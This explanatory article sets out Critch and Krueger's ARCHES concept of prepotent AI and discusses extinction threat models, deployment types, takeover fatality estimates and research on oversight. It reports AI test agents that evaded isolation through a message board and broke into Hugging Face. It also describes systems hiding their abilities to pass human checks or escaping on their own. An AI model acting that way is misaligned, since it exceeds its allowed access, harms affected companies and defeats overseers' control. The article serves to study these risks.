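# Prepotent AI: the ARCHES concept of artificial intelligence that humanity cannot stop

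## What prepotent AI means

Prepotent AI is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. The term comes from a 2020 technical report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Critch was then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. They wanted a name for AI that would end human control over the Earth's future, and they wanted the name to still make sense if engineers built AI in a way nobody foresaw in 2020.

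### Origin and aims

CHAI announced the work on 30 May 2020 in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”*. Critch and Krueger wrote the paper for AI researchers of any level who already cared somewhat about human survival and wanted to start on the technical problems. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They examined how 29 research directions bear on that risk, but did not rank them or try to show that extinction is likely.

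Critch and Krueger chose extinction over the wider class of global catastrophes because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. Stagnation or a badly flawed future might be as bad, but a debate about which futures are bad enough would have taken over the discussion. Humanity has survived natural hazards for 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never yet happened, therefore puts the risk of extinction from natural causes in the next century at (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1%. Critch and Krueger call this calculation naive and treat the result as an upper figure. They conclude that if humanity goes extinct within a century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause, and AI is one of several ways that could happen.

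### The definition

The definition uses a very broad notion of an AI system, which covers "any collection of one or more automated decision-making units". Neither the units nor the people who made them need to cooperate. A chess program is an AI system, and so are a thousand trading programs competing on one stock exchange, taken together. Critch and Krueger later apply this broad notion to an economy of autonomous corporations that mine, manufacture and trade without humans. Such an economy might be prepotent even if no single program in it is very powerful.

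An AI system or technology is prepotent, relative to humanity, if it meets two conditions:

- *At least as impactful as humanity.* If someone deploys it, the changes that follow would be "at least as significant" as everything people have done to transform the Earth up to now, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
- *Unstoppable to humanity.* If someone deploys it, no "concurrently existing collective of humans" could reverse or stop those changes, even if every member of the collective suddenly agreed that they should. Merely altering the character of the impact does not count as stopping it.

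Both conditions concern what would happen if a system were released, so a program on a disk in a locked room can already be prepotent.

Critch and Krueger set politics aside by assuming that people agree unanimously, and consider only what they could then do. Their definition also requires that no collective be able to stop the system, so one that a single company could halt is not prepotent, even if everyone else would be helpless.

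The rule about altering the impact distinguishes stopping a system from steering it. Suppose people could push an expanding network of automated mines off the land and onto the seabed, but could not halt its growth. The network would still be prepotent. Critch and Krueger accept that humanity might keep some ability to "channel or direct" what a prepotent system does.

Neither condition requires harm, so an unstoppable transformation could in principle be good. Prepotent AI that would leave the human species unable to survive is called misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI). "Prepotent" is a rare English adjective meaning "very powerful". Its cognates in several Romance languages mean "arrogant" or "despotic", which is more specific than the meaning intended in ARCHES.

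### Three capabilities that might suffice

Critch and Krueger think it is probably possible to build a prepotent system. They reason that humans are a product of random evolution and natural selection, so it would be surprising if nothing could surpass us at controlling our physical environment. Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that might each be enough to make a system prepotent.

*Technological autonomy* is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new, independent research. A system with this ability might build a prepotent system if whatever sets its priorities directed it to do so. It might also become prepotent itself by expanding its activities in the physical world until people could no longer contend with them, as other animals cannot contend with the spread of human industry.

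*Replication speed* would be enough to make an AI system prepotent if the system copied itself and consumed the Earth's resources too quickly for civilization to intervene. A virus similarly takes apart the cells of a large organism for material to copy itself, and the organism dies as a side effect. The virus only has to solve the narrow problem of overwhelming or getting around the immune system, which it can do without being more intelligent than its host in any natural sense.

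Much of the argument that prepotence does not require general intelligence depends on this example. It shows that prepotence without general intelligence is possible, but it is less useful for judging how likely that is, because civilization has defenses that an immune system lacks. People can study a replicator, cut its power supply and design a countermeasure for that specific threat. An AI system that overcame all of these defenses might need much broader abilities than a virus has.

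*Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust, which one man's highly influential words did much to bring about at a time of geopolitical unrest. An AI system that holds power only through persuasion is not yet prepotent, because people could still stop it if they all suddenly agreed to. It becomes prepotent when persuasion has gained it something people could not take back even by unanimous agreement, such as control of weapons or power stations. ARCHES allows for this distinction, since it claims only that manipulation "could enable" prepotence.

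The worry that people could lose control of machines is much older than the term "prepotent AI." Critch and Krueger quote Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 described machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete.

### Neighboring concepts

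The closest concept to prepotent AI is transformative AI, a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as transformative AI that humans could not stop. An AI system that did most of the world's work but could still be shut down would be transformative but not prepotent. The impact condition for prepotent AI matches Open Philanthropy's term only roughly, as Critch and Krueger acknowledge. Taken literally, it sets a higher bar, because matching the impact of one revolution is less than matching everything humanity has done to the Earth.

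The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Critch and Krueger object that a system could threaten human survival with far less capability. A system could also be dangerous without being human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across the full range of subjects. On the web page for their paper *ARCHES* (2020), Critch describes prepotence as "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence". CHAI added that prepotent AI is likely to arrive before superintelligence.

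Prepotence is a weaker condition than superintelligence in that it requires less breadth of ability, but it also requires enormous effects, which do not follow from intelligence alone. A human-level AI running on one computer in an office would have no such effects. A superintelligence that reliably shut down on request would not be prepotent either. So neither property implies the other by definition. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. If he is right, a superintelligence would probably also be prepotent, but this is a claim about how such a system would behave.

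Critch and Krueger's ARCHES defines prepotent AI without assuming that the system is a rational agent. Bostrom's argument uses the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist interference. Such arguments seem to presuppose something close to a rational agent, with goals and beliefs that guide its actions, which a virus, for example, does not have. ARCHES instead classifies AI systems by their effects on society, so that the concept applies to tools, agents and groups of machines alike. It also describes people as delegating tasks to AI systems, which keeps attention on the humans who remain accountable. The drawback is that a definition by effects is of little help until somebody can predict the effects, whereas knowing an agent's goals gives some idea of what it will do.

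Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also uses the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Critch and Krueger do not use the phrase, and either a decisive strategic advantage or prepotent AI could exist without the other. A government whose AI weapons could subdue every rival would hold a decisive strategic advantage, but its AI would not be prepotent so long as the government could switch it off, because the government is a collective of humans. Conversely, a swarm of self-copying machines that stripped the Earth's soil might be prepotent even if no human or machine had gained a strategic advantage. The holder of an advantage can also decline to use it, while prepotence depends on what deploying the AI would bring about.

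### Hard cases

A harmful system that people could switch off, but cannot agree to switch off, is not prepotent on a literal reading of the definition. Critch and Krueger warn of a similar case, in which an AI system might become so deeply involved in something like food distribution that shutting it down is no longer politically viable. If everyone is assumed to agree, that political obstacle disappears, and the system counts as stoppable even if the real deadlock lasts forever. They also set no limit on how much harm stopping a system may cause, so it is still stoppable if people could shut it down only by causing a famine. Critch and Krueger's web page describes prepotent AI more loosely, as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated effort, and this description might cover the system.

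The difference matters for what Critch and Krueger call extinctive AI, meaning systems that lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every step. They classify these systems as prepotent AI. That seems wrong for a system with a working off switch that nobody presses, because it could cause human extinction without ever being prepotent. Anyone who assumes that only prepotent AI could cause extinction will overlook such systems.

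Suppose an AI system alters the atmosphere in a week and then breaks down for good. Critch and Krueger do not discuss such a case, but their wording mostly settles it. The unstoppability condition applies to the impact, not the machine, so the breakdown does not matter. The system was prepotent if people could neither halt the change during that week nor restore the air afterwards.

A change that people could halt halfway but never undo is harder to classify. On one reading, it is not prepotent because people can stop it, even if the finished half already exceeds everything humanity had done before. On another, the finished half is an impact in its own right and meets both conditions. Both readings fit the text. The choice between them matters most for slow, cumulative damage, which people can stop at any time but cannot reverse.

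Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity counts as able to stop a runaway AI system if people could defeat it only by using a second AI system that they control. They suggest that nearly prepotent systems might keep one another in check for the safety of humanity, which makes most sense if such help counts. But if it does, the same program could be prepotent one year and not the next because somebody had built a better defensive AI in between.

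ARCHES defines an AI system broadly enough to include a collection of decision-making units, so the runaway and the defender together also count as one AI system. That larger system may be prepotent if people cannot call the defender off. Critch and Krueger apply the same reasoning to a war between AI systems from hostile development teams. If the war makes the Earth unsurvivable, they count the warring systems together as the misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI). A group of AI systems may therefore be prepotent even if none of them is prepotent alone.

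Finally, a system can become prepotent without changing, because war has weakened humanity. Critch and Krueger explicitly describe the lethal version, in which an AI system already in use becomes an MPAI because a conflict between humans has destroyed the resources or coordination people would otherwise have used to control or survive it. The phrase "concurrently existing" implies the same for prepotence in general, since it refers to the people alive at the time and not to humanity at its strongest. The impact condition, however, does not become easier to meet when humanity is weakened. It compares the system's impact with everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, so a system with modest impact is not prepotent merely because the survivors of a nuclear war cannot turn it off.

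### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

A real case shows how much narrower the notion of prepotence is than the notion of an AI system. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate through a message board. Many of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

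These agents were one AI system by the definition in ARCHES, which allows a system to be a collection of decision-making units. They qualified even though OpenAI had started them separately on many different tasks and METR found that their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. When Critch and Krueger consider how one person can direct a number of machines, however, they treat units as distinct if each is tightly integrated internally and has only a narrow communication channel to the others. They would therefore count these agents as many systems for that purpose. They accept that both descriptions can be useful.

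The agents meet neither condition for prepotence. Their impact was far too small. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a serious intrusion into two companies' computers, in which some private data was taken but OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. The agents could also be stopped, and this required only staff at two companies, not all of humanity acting together. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. OpenAI began to halt the test runs on July 19, and it quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible, which are the stored numbers the model needs to run.

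The late response raises the question of whether people count as able to stop an AI system when they don't realize they need to. By OpenAI's account, one internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know of the board or grasp its significance. People could have ended the activity at any point in those weeks had they understood what it was. Critch and Krueger's definition leaves the question open because it stipulates that humans agree, but not that they know what is happening. If people still count as able to stop a system when they don't realize they need to, then a perfectly hidden AI system is not prepotent until they could no longer stop it even if they discovered it.

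## Misaligned prepotent AI: why it would be fatal and how it could be deployed

A prepotent AI would not necessarily wipe out humanity. Critch and Krueger define misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) as any prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions that the human species cannot survive. They also call such a system "unsurvivable."

### Where the line falls

AI alignment usually means getting an AI system to behave well according to someone else's values, such as those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Alignment comes in degrees, and people's values differ, so it is hard to say where poor alignment becomes misalignment. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment, though they accept that another threshold might suit work less concerned with extinction. This threshold excludes some terrible outcomes. For example,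 a prepotent system that destroyed the biosphere but kept a few thousand people alive in shelters indefinitely would not be an MPAI.

ARCHES leaves open what it means to "bring about" unsurvivable conditions. If one AI system builds another, and the second poisons the air, the first may or may not count as a misaligned prepotent AI. Anyone who claims that a system will not bring about such conditions has to first settle what the phrase means.

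Critch and Krueger also hold that every unsurvivable system is prepotent. Half of this follows from the definitions. If people could stop or reverse the lethal change, they could survive it, so an unsurvivable system must also be unstoppable. The impact condition is harder to satisfy. A system could spread an incurable disease, kill every human and then shut down, leaving the forests, oceans and climate as they were. It would have changed the Earth less than farming and industry did, unless human extinction itself counts as a change on that scale. Counting it is reasonable, but the definition does not clearly require it.

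The main argument that prepotent AI would be fatal starts from a vast physical change to the Earth, so it gives no reason to expect a system that kills everyone and changes little else. Concern about a system that kills people with engineered diseases therefore needs a different argument.

With extinctive AI, by contrast, people could die out on an Earth that remained habitable. Critch and Krueger place such systems between prepotent AI and MPAI, which makes sense if people could survive the AI's transformation of the Earth but not stop it. For example, machines might permanently take over the economy and give everyone a comfortable life with artificial companions, and people might gradually stop having children, even though any generation could reverse the decline. Critch and Krueger say this possibility may be very important, but they set it aside, partly because they suspect that prepotent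 AI would be unsurvivable by default.

### The order of deployment events

A deployment event occurs when somebody deploys a system of a given kind, or when a system already in use becomes one of that kind. By these definitions, every MPAI is prepotent and every prepotent system is transformative. The three events must therefore come in a fixed order, though they can also coincide:

- *Transformative AI deployment.* An enormous change to the Earth will follow, but people may still be able to stop or reverse it.
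- *Prepotent AI deployment.* People can no longer stop or reverse the change, though they may be able to channel it.
- *MPAI deployment.* People can no longer prevent human extinction.

The MPAI event is the moment when humanity loses the ability to save itself, though the last human might die generations later. A prepotent system can also become misaligned after years of use, so fifty good years would not prove that people were safe.

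### The Human Fragility Argument

Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI would probably be fatal if nobody worked to make it safe. They call this the Human Fragility Argument, and it starts from the premise that humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines need much less, and engineers already build them to work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore kill humans, including many in which machines could run well.

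The next premise is that a prepotent AI changes the whole Earth and people cannot stop it, which is true by definition. Many kinds of change would violate some condition for human life if they continued long enough. Any particular path to extinction is unlikely, but there are many paths. Critch and Krueger conclude that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily chosen planet would be. Coordinated safety work would reduce the danger, but they say nobody can tell by how much without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity alive.

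Small risks to human survival can add up. Suppose, as an illustration, that survival depends on 20 independent conditions and that an unstoppable transformation has a 5% chance of violating each one. The chance that it violates at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the chance for each condition is only 1%, the overall chance is about 18%.

These totals depend heavily on assuming that the conditions fail independently. With the same 5% chances, the total would be 5% if all the conditions always failed together, and 100% if no two could fail together. Real conditions share causes of failure. Waste heat, for example, could damage the climate, water supplies and crops at once. They also share protection, since a system that kept the air breathable for people's sake would probably not poison their water. The calculation therefore leaves out the most important question, whether anything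 in the system favors human survival.

Humans are also harder to wipe out than their bodily needs alone would suggest. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, describes how his team tried to work out how AI could cause extinction. The team judged that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could be enough to eventually revive the species.

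The team found two plausible routes to extinction. One was a combination of engineered pathogens, if the AI could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. The other was secretly producing a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. Vermeer stresses that neither could happen by accident. The AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and be able to keep going without humans.

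This is good evidence against accidental extinction while people can still intervene, but weaker evidence about prepotent AI, which people could not stop. The greenhouse gas figure even supports the fragility premise. A few hundred megatons is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, so an unstoppable industry could emit that much of these gases as a by-product.

### Real systems are not random draws

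*The Problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes one of the strongest recent cases that extinction is the default outcome. Unlike Critch and Krueger, MIRI starts from a superintelligent AI with goals and, like Bostrom, expects almost any goal to bring such an AI into conflict with humans over resources and control. Even if the AI did not see humans as a threat, waste and heat from its self-copying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

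MIRI compares the AI's possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Not knowing which ticket will come up does not make winning as likely as losing. But developers do not pick AI systems at random. They choose the training data, test the results and discard systems that behave badly. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the danger depends on the range of systems people are likely to build, and therefore on how hard they work on safety.

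Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more specific reason for doubt in a January 2026 essay quoted in the commentary *On the Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that AI models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human work they train on. If so, the systems that companies build come from a small and unusual subset of possible minds.

MIRI replies to this kind of objection that training for a goal does not reliably produce that goal. Natural selection favored reproduction, but it gave humans a taste for sugar and fat that no longer guides them well now that they can invent junk food. On this view, developers shape the system but cannot predict what goals it will have once it is much more powerful. The comparison with a random planet does not support this claim, which is about training methods.

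A related dispute is whether experience with weaker systems would help. In a comment thread under *The Problem*, one critic estimates that a three-year period with AI of roughly human ability would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Another commenter replies that however much a city learns from raising a small dragon, it still has to be right the first time it deals with one strong enough to burn it down. The critic responds that lessons often carry over to new conditions, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Neither analogy settles whether lessons from weaker AI would carry over to stronger AI.

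### A little kindness might be enough

People might also survive if the AI cared about them even slightly. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Because the AI could eventually use resources far beyond the Earth, it would lose well under a billionth of those resources to the delay. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to accept this loss, either because it cared a little or because others, such as aliens it met later, would reward it.

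A small motive to spare humans might not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, or never act on such a minor priority. Several AI systems might be in an industrial race in which any system that spared humans would fall behind. Greenblatt says people could also die in the takeover itself, or because an AI actively wants to kill them. If misaligned AI seizes effectively all power, he expects about half of humanity to die and puts the chance of complete extinction at around 25%.

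Critics think he overestimates the AI's kindness. One commenter on his notes puts the chance that it would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%. The commenter reasons that if developers had managed to make an AI care about humans for their own sake, it probably would not have taken over. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suspect that picking up preferences from one's surroundings is a human quirk that AI would not share.

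In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argues that people would fight back rather than wait while the oceans boiled. Either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average.

These percentages are personal guesses. Greenblatt agrees with the other side that humans are fragile enough that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, if AI had all the power and no motive to keep them alive. But he disputes that the AI would be indifferent. His 25% assumes a deliberate takeover by AI that is already misaligned, whereas a prepotent system need not seize power or have goals at all. The figure therefore does not estimate how often prepotent AI would be misaligned.

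### Could people run it safely?

Critch and Krueger use research on industrial accidents to consider whether prepotent AI could be managed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that we should expect catastrophic failures in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. If AI turned the whole world into such a system, disaster would be the default outcome. Research on highly reliable organizations is more encouraging. It suggests that well-run hazardous systems can operate for decades without incident.

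Decades would not be enough, however, because people could never switch a prepotent system off. For example, a hypothetical 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year adds up to about 5% over fifty years but 63% over a thousand. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone should take this risk when people could build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent. They do not name any benefit that only prepotent AI could provide. But people could end up with an MPAI without ever deciding that the risk was worth taking.

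### Five ways to deploy an MPAI

Critch and Krueger sort MPAI deployments with a series of yes-or-no questions about the developers. The first "yes" decides the type, and a case with no "yes" counts as voluntary, so the five types cover every possibility.

1. *Uncoordinated development: was no single team mainly responsible?* Suppose one group deploys a system that manages machine learning projects and is not prepotent only because it lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system finds it and uses it. Neither group has tried to make the combination safe. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that each keep emitting carbon, and warn of "AI pollution."
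2. *Unrecognized prepotence: did the team fail to see that the system was or would become prepotent?* Its safety work would then rest on false assumptions, which makes misalignment more likely too. The system might have learned to hide its abilities in order to get past human checks. Hiding could also arise without any planning, if developers kept rejecting versions that showed dangerous abilities and so kept the ones that concealed them.
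3. *Unrecognized misalignment: did the team fail to see that the system was or would become unsurvivable?* The developers might know that it is prepotent and hope to use it for a permanent good, but overestimate how well aligned it is.
4. *Involuntary deployment: did it happen without the team's permission?* Staff might release the system by mistake while studying its dangers. Hackers or soldiers might seize it, or it might acquire the goal of being deployed and find its own way out. A system already in use could also become an MPAI through interactions that its developers failed to control, or because humanity had grown weaker.
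5. *Voluntary deployment: none of the above.* The developers might not care whether humanity survives, or might hope to control the system and threaten their enemies with it. They might also have been persuaded by a confused moral argument, perhaps one that an AI system produced.

The order of the questions affects the label. If thieves deploy a system whose makers never realized it was prepotent, the case counts as unrecognized prepotence, although the deployment was also involuntary.

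Someone might deploy misaligned prepotent AI voluntarily, because some people would welcome AI that replaced humanity. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes people at AI companies who believe that replacing humans with "superior" AI would be good.

Critch and Krueger also name four social conditions that make these deployments more likely, without claiming that the list is complete:

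- *Unsafe development races.* Competing teams take effort away from safety and security to get ahead, which raises the risk of all five types. A military group that was losing might even deploy an MPAI on purpose.
- *Economic displacement of humans.* AI systems do most of the producing and trading, so people lose the economic power to bid for their own survival.
- *Human enfeeblement.* People who rely on AI become physically or mentally weaker and manage dangerous technology badly.
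- *Impaired discussion of extinction risk.* False alarms, party politics, secrecy about dangerous information or associations with science fiction make it hard to talk about the problem seriously.

### The self-sustaining machine economy

Economic displacement could produce an MPAI that nobody set out to build. ARCHES gives an example in which idealistic people create autonomous corporations to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient and transparent. These corporations outcompete and replace human institutions. Other autonomous corporations take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials. Eventually some group of corporations can sustain and expand an economy without human workers or customers. Humans can then no longer influence these corporations through trade, because they have nothing the corporations need.

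Critch and Krueger say that this could make the machine economy as a whole prepotent. Even without the power to trade, people might still have laws, armies and access to power stations, and the definition of prepotence assumes that they all agree to use them. The economy becomes prepotent only if it can also withstand that united effort, for example because machines control the weapons or can repair damage faster than people can cause it.

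The Human Fragility Argument implies that the economy's use of resources and its waste would then endanger people by default. To prevent this, the leading corporations would have to coordinate to provide, or at least allow, something like welfare and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to anything humans produce. Greenblatt hopes that humans would be spared because doing so may take only a small share of the resources within reach. That hope is weakest here, because a corporation in a close race could lose if it alone gave up that share.

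Critch and Krueger classify this case as uncoordinated development, because no person or institution would be responsible for the whole economy. They call for coordination mechanisms that keep humans, and AI systems aligned with them, economically relevant. Competition would work against this. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages.

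Such an economy is not possible yet. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) what AI would need to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and construct the buildings that house them. She thinks AI could reach this point within five years and probably will within ten.

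In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people. Lee, a technology journalist, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. He points out that robots lack the dexterity and durability of human bodies, and that much of what chip workers know has never been written down. Cotra thinks robots' bodies are less of an obstacle than their limited intelligence, which she expects to improve quickly. She adds that companies could train AI on chip workers' unwritten skills because automating them would be profitable.

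This disagreement matters for prepotence because people could stop an economy that still needed their labor by all refusing to work. Lee thinks that a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces. That AI would not be prepotent if the people it directed could end its rule by all refusing to follow its instructions.

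## The research directions and what they do about prepotence

People have a better chance of stopping an economy of machines if they understand the machines, can direct them and know how to shut them down. Critch and Krueger arrange their 29 research directions around these abilities. They drew the directions from different areas of AI research, including work that people would probably do anyway for other reasons. Almost every direction comes with a warning about side effects, because omitting everything with a possible harmful use would have left "a very empty document".

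### The delegation grid

Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They classify each case by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems. One person using one assistant is single/single delegation. When several companies rely on separate systems that affect one another, the delegation is multi/multi. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but Critch and Krueger leave open when that is true.

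They think people need three abilities to delegate successfully:

- *Comprehension:* understanding how an AI system works and what it will do.
- *Instruction:* conveying to the system what it should do.
- *Control:* keeping or regaining control of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed.

A manager similarly needs to know what an employee can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his building pass if he behaves erratically. Critch and Krueger treat pulling a plug as control because it overrides anything a person types or says to the machine, although it could also be seen as an instruction.

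| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
| Single/multi | 13–16 | 17–20 | none |
| Multi/single | 21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| Multi/multi | 26 | 27 | 28–29 |

Twelve of the directions concern one person and one system, called single/single delegation, and only four concern many of both. Earlier technical work on catastrophic AI risk focused even more on single/single delegation, and most of it considered nothing else.

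The empty cell, for one person controlling many systems, matters a great deal for prepotence. Critch and Krueger describe problems there but could not identify research that would begin to solve them. For example, it is unclear what shutting down a system means if it can first send its code to another system. Shutting down many systems at once can also be dangerous even if shutting down any one of them is safe, just as a hospital can manage for a day without one doctor but not without all of them. Shutting down only some of the systems might be worse, as if air traffic controllers stopped work while pilots kept taking off. People may therefore be unable to stop a group of machines safely even if every machine has an off switch.

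### Why safer assistants could make the world less safe

Critch and Krueger expect that a method for delegating to one powerful system will soon lead to many stakeholders and many systems. They call this the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders will want a share of control because the system could have large effects. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question. The number of systems will grow because the creators can sell copies and rival groups will try to reproduce what they have seen. Language models have already spread in both ways.

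Critch and Krueger expect research on single/single delegation to benefit research on multi/multi delegation, because learning how one person can safely use one system should help researchers understand more complicated cases. But deploying the results can create new safety problems. Suppose a breakthrough makes AI assistants reliably follow their owners' wishes, and companies quickly release them to many competing owners. The designers tested how each assistant treats its owner, but not how thousands of assistants affect one another. Although the breakthrough improved every assistant, it also led to a situation that nobody knows how to manage.

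Single/single solutions might also make competing developers more willing to deploy nearly prepotent systems, or encourage people to rely on methods that work only on weaker systems. Society usually learns from releasing a technology too early, but it could not learn from a mistake that caused extinction.

It is uncertain whether people could manage the transition without new technical tools. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as a reason for hope. Countries signed this agreement to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a reason for doubt, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs with competing owners helped send stock prices plunging. The examples differ most in how much time people had. Diplomacy worked on the ozone problem, which developed over years, but it could not have helped during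 a crash that was over within the day.

Critch and Krueger do not predict which example AI will resemble, but they argue that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in detail before the world urgently needs solutions. Single/single research still matters under this argument, since they think more complex arrangements are very unlikely to go well if people cannot get even one system to serve one person. But research on those arrangements needs to keep pace. That may be difficult in companies that sell what their researchers develop, because a research result there can become a product almost immediately.

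### Capacity oversight criteria

Direction 26 deals with prepotence most directly. Researchers would try to identify which capacities are necessary, and which are sufficient, for a research group to develop prepotent AI. These might include large amounts of data, communication bandwidth or processing power. Governments could then require groups with such capacities to register and undergo audits, so that outsiders could examine systems that would otherwise remain secret.

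Necessary and sufficient capacities would be useful in different ways. Suppose researchers showed that nobody could build prepotent AI with fewer than 10,000 chips of a certain kind. Regulators could then safely ignore smaller groups, at least for this purpose. If researchers also showed that a million chips would be enough for any competent group, regulators could treat every group with that many as able to build it. They would still be unsure about groups in between. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

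Critch and Krueger compare this to farming rules in the United States, many of which apply only when a farm reaches a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage. For AI, they say society will eventually have to draw lines between four kinds of computing activity:

1. activities that are obviously safe;
2. activities that require developers to take their own precautions;
3. activities that require oversight by an outside regulator;
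4. activities that nobody may carry out under any conditions, such as developing a misaligned prepotent system.

Critch and Krueger think it should be easy to agree that a group able to develop and deploy prepotent AI needs outside oversight. Many people would want oversight long before that point, while others worry that regulation would stifle innovation, so Critch and Krueger look for a minimum that both sides could accept.

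Researchers cannot find the limits by building many prepotent systems, so Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, where researchers can measure how much extra speed or memory a program needs to beat people or other programs. Another starting point is the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. Engineers often have to limit how much one network computes so that it does not outperform the other too early in training.

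Researchers could then combine mathematical models of human thinking with general findings about when a fast learner overwhelms a slow one. This might help them estimate what resources would let an AI system learn too quickly for society to adapt. The eventual goal is a theory that predicts which of two systems would dominate, so that researchers don't have to make them compete to find out.

Such a theory could be useful well before prepotent AI is possible. Critch and Krueger suggest that two human populations might agree not to develop AI that would make either "relatively prepotent" toward the other, meaning competitively dominant. Such dominance resembles Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and a group could have it while still being able to switch off its AI.

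A system's success in games may be weak evidence of whether people could stop it in the real world. Games have fixed rules, and the losing player cannot shut down the winner or pass a law against it. Any limit based on computing power would also go out of date as better algorithms did more with the same hardware.

A more serious problem is that Direction 26 considers what a given research group can build, but Critch and Krueger warn elsewhere that several groups' work might accidentally combine to produce prepotent AI. Every group could stay below the limit while the combination exceeded it. To prevent this, Critch and Krueger call for separate assessments of whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could be combined dangerously.

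They also warn that research on capacity limits could itself increase the danger:

- Experiments in which AI systems compete for dominance could favor systems with a general tendency to dominate, including over humanity.
- Published findings could tell malicious people what they need to acquire.
- Developers might gather just less computing power than would trigger an audit, as drivers tend to drive at or near the speed limit.

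Critch and Krueger recommend setting audit requirements on the assumption that many developers will stay just below the threshold for an audit. Regulators would therefore have to set that threshold well below the level they considered dangerous.

### Legal thresholds in late 2026

The rules closest to Direction 26 are based on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would define an advanced AI system as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket.

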